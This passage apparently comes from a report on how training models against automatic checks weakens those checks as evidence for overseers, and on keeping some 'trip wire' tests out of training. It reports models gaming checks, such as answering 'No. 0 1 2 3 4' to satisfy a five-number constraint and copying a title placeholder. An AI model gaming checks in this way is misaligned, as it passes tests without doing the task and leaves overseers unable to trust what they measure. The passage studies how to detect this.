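Suppose 10% of rewrites contain some error outside the numbers. Before training, the check flags 40% of those rewrites and 2% of the others. Training then makes number errors a tenth as common in both groups.

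| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrites that fail, per 1,000 | 58 | 6 |
| Share of failures with another error | 69% | 69% |
| Share of passes with another error | 6.4% | 9.7% |

Readers benefit because far fewer doses are wrong. A failure is still as strong a warning as before, but an overseer sees one much less often. A pass is now almost no evidence about the rest of the rewrite, since 10% of all rewrites have another error anyway. If training also raised the rate of other errors to 15%, about 14.5% of the rewrites that pass would contain one. A rewrite that passed would then be more than twice as likely to contain another error as one that passed before training.

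Yoon and colleagues found a similar change in real outputs. A model's passing answers were worse after training than before it. They also found that leading models with higher constraint scores tended to give worse answers, so someone choosing a model by that score alone could easily pick a worse one. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote a good explanation when given a request alone. When the request also required exactly five numbers, it answered "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which a program that counts numbers would pass.

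An overseer needs to know whether a developer trained the model on the check, because measurements of the check's recall from before that training no longer apply.

### Keeping some invariants out of training

Developers can preserve part of the evidence by training on some invariants and reserving others for testing. Guo and colleagues did this with requests that invite a shortcut, which they call trip wires. One asks for a blog title in double angle brackets and shows the word "title" as a placeholder. A program checks whether the response copies the placeholder instead of writing a title. The result never affects the reward, so training gives the model no incentive to evade this particular test.

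When Guo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on exact checks alone, it took the shortcut in up to 66% of these requests. In another comparison, their judge of the user's intent reduced the rate from 14.5% to 7.6%. The ordinary benchmark, IFEval, would not have revealed the problem, because a model trained without that judge scored 90% on it while often taking shortcuts.

The held-out invariants should also differ in kind from the trained ones. After training, Yoon and colleagues' models satisfied many more of the IFBench constraints, which they had never trained on, but their answers got worse. A developer who held out only those constraints would have thought the training had gone well. Pyatkin and colleagues found that leaving out the training constraints on letter case, or those on format, barely affected the overall IFEval score, so skill at one kind of constraint can carry over to another.

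If the reward checks the doses in a leaflet, a held-out test of the dates would mostly measure whether the model copies numbers well in general. It would be better to hold out who should take the drug, how certain each warning is, or which side effect belongs to which drug. These are harder to check, but people can do some of the checking because a developer needs to check only a sample of outputs, not every training attempt.

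A held-out invariant can become a less reliable test even if it is never part of the reward. If a developer trains 20 versions of a model and releases the one with the best held-out score, that choice also favours versions that scored well by chance. The developer then needs another set of invariants that was used in neither training nor selection.
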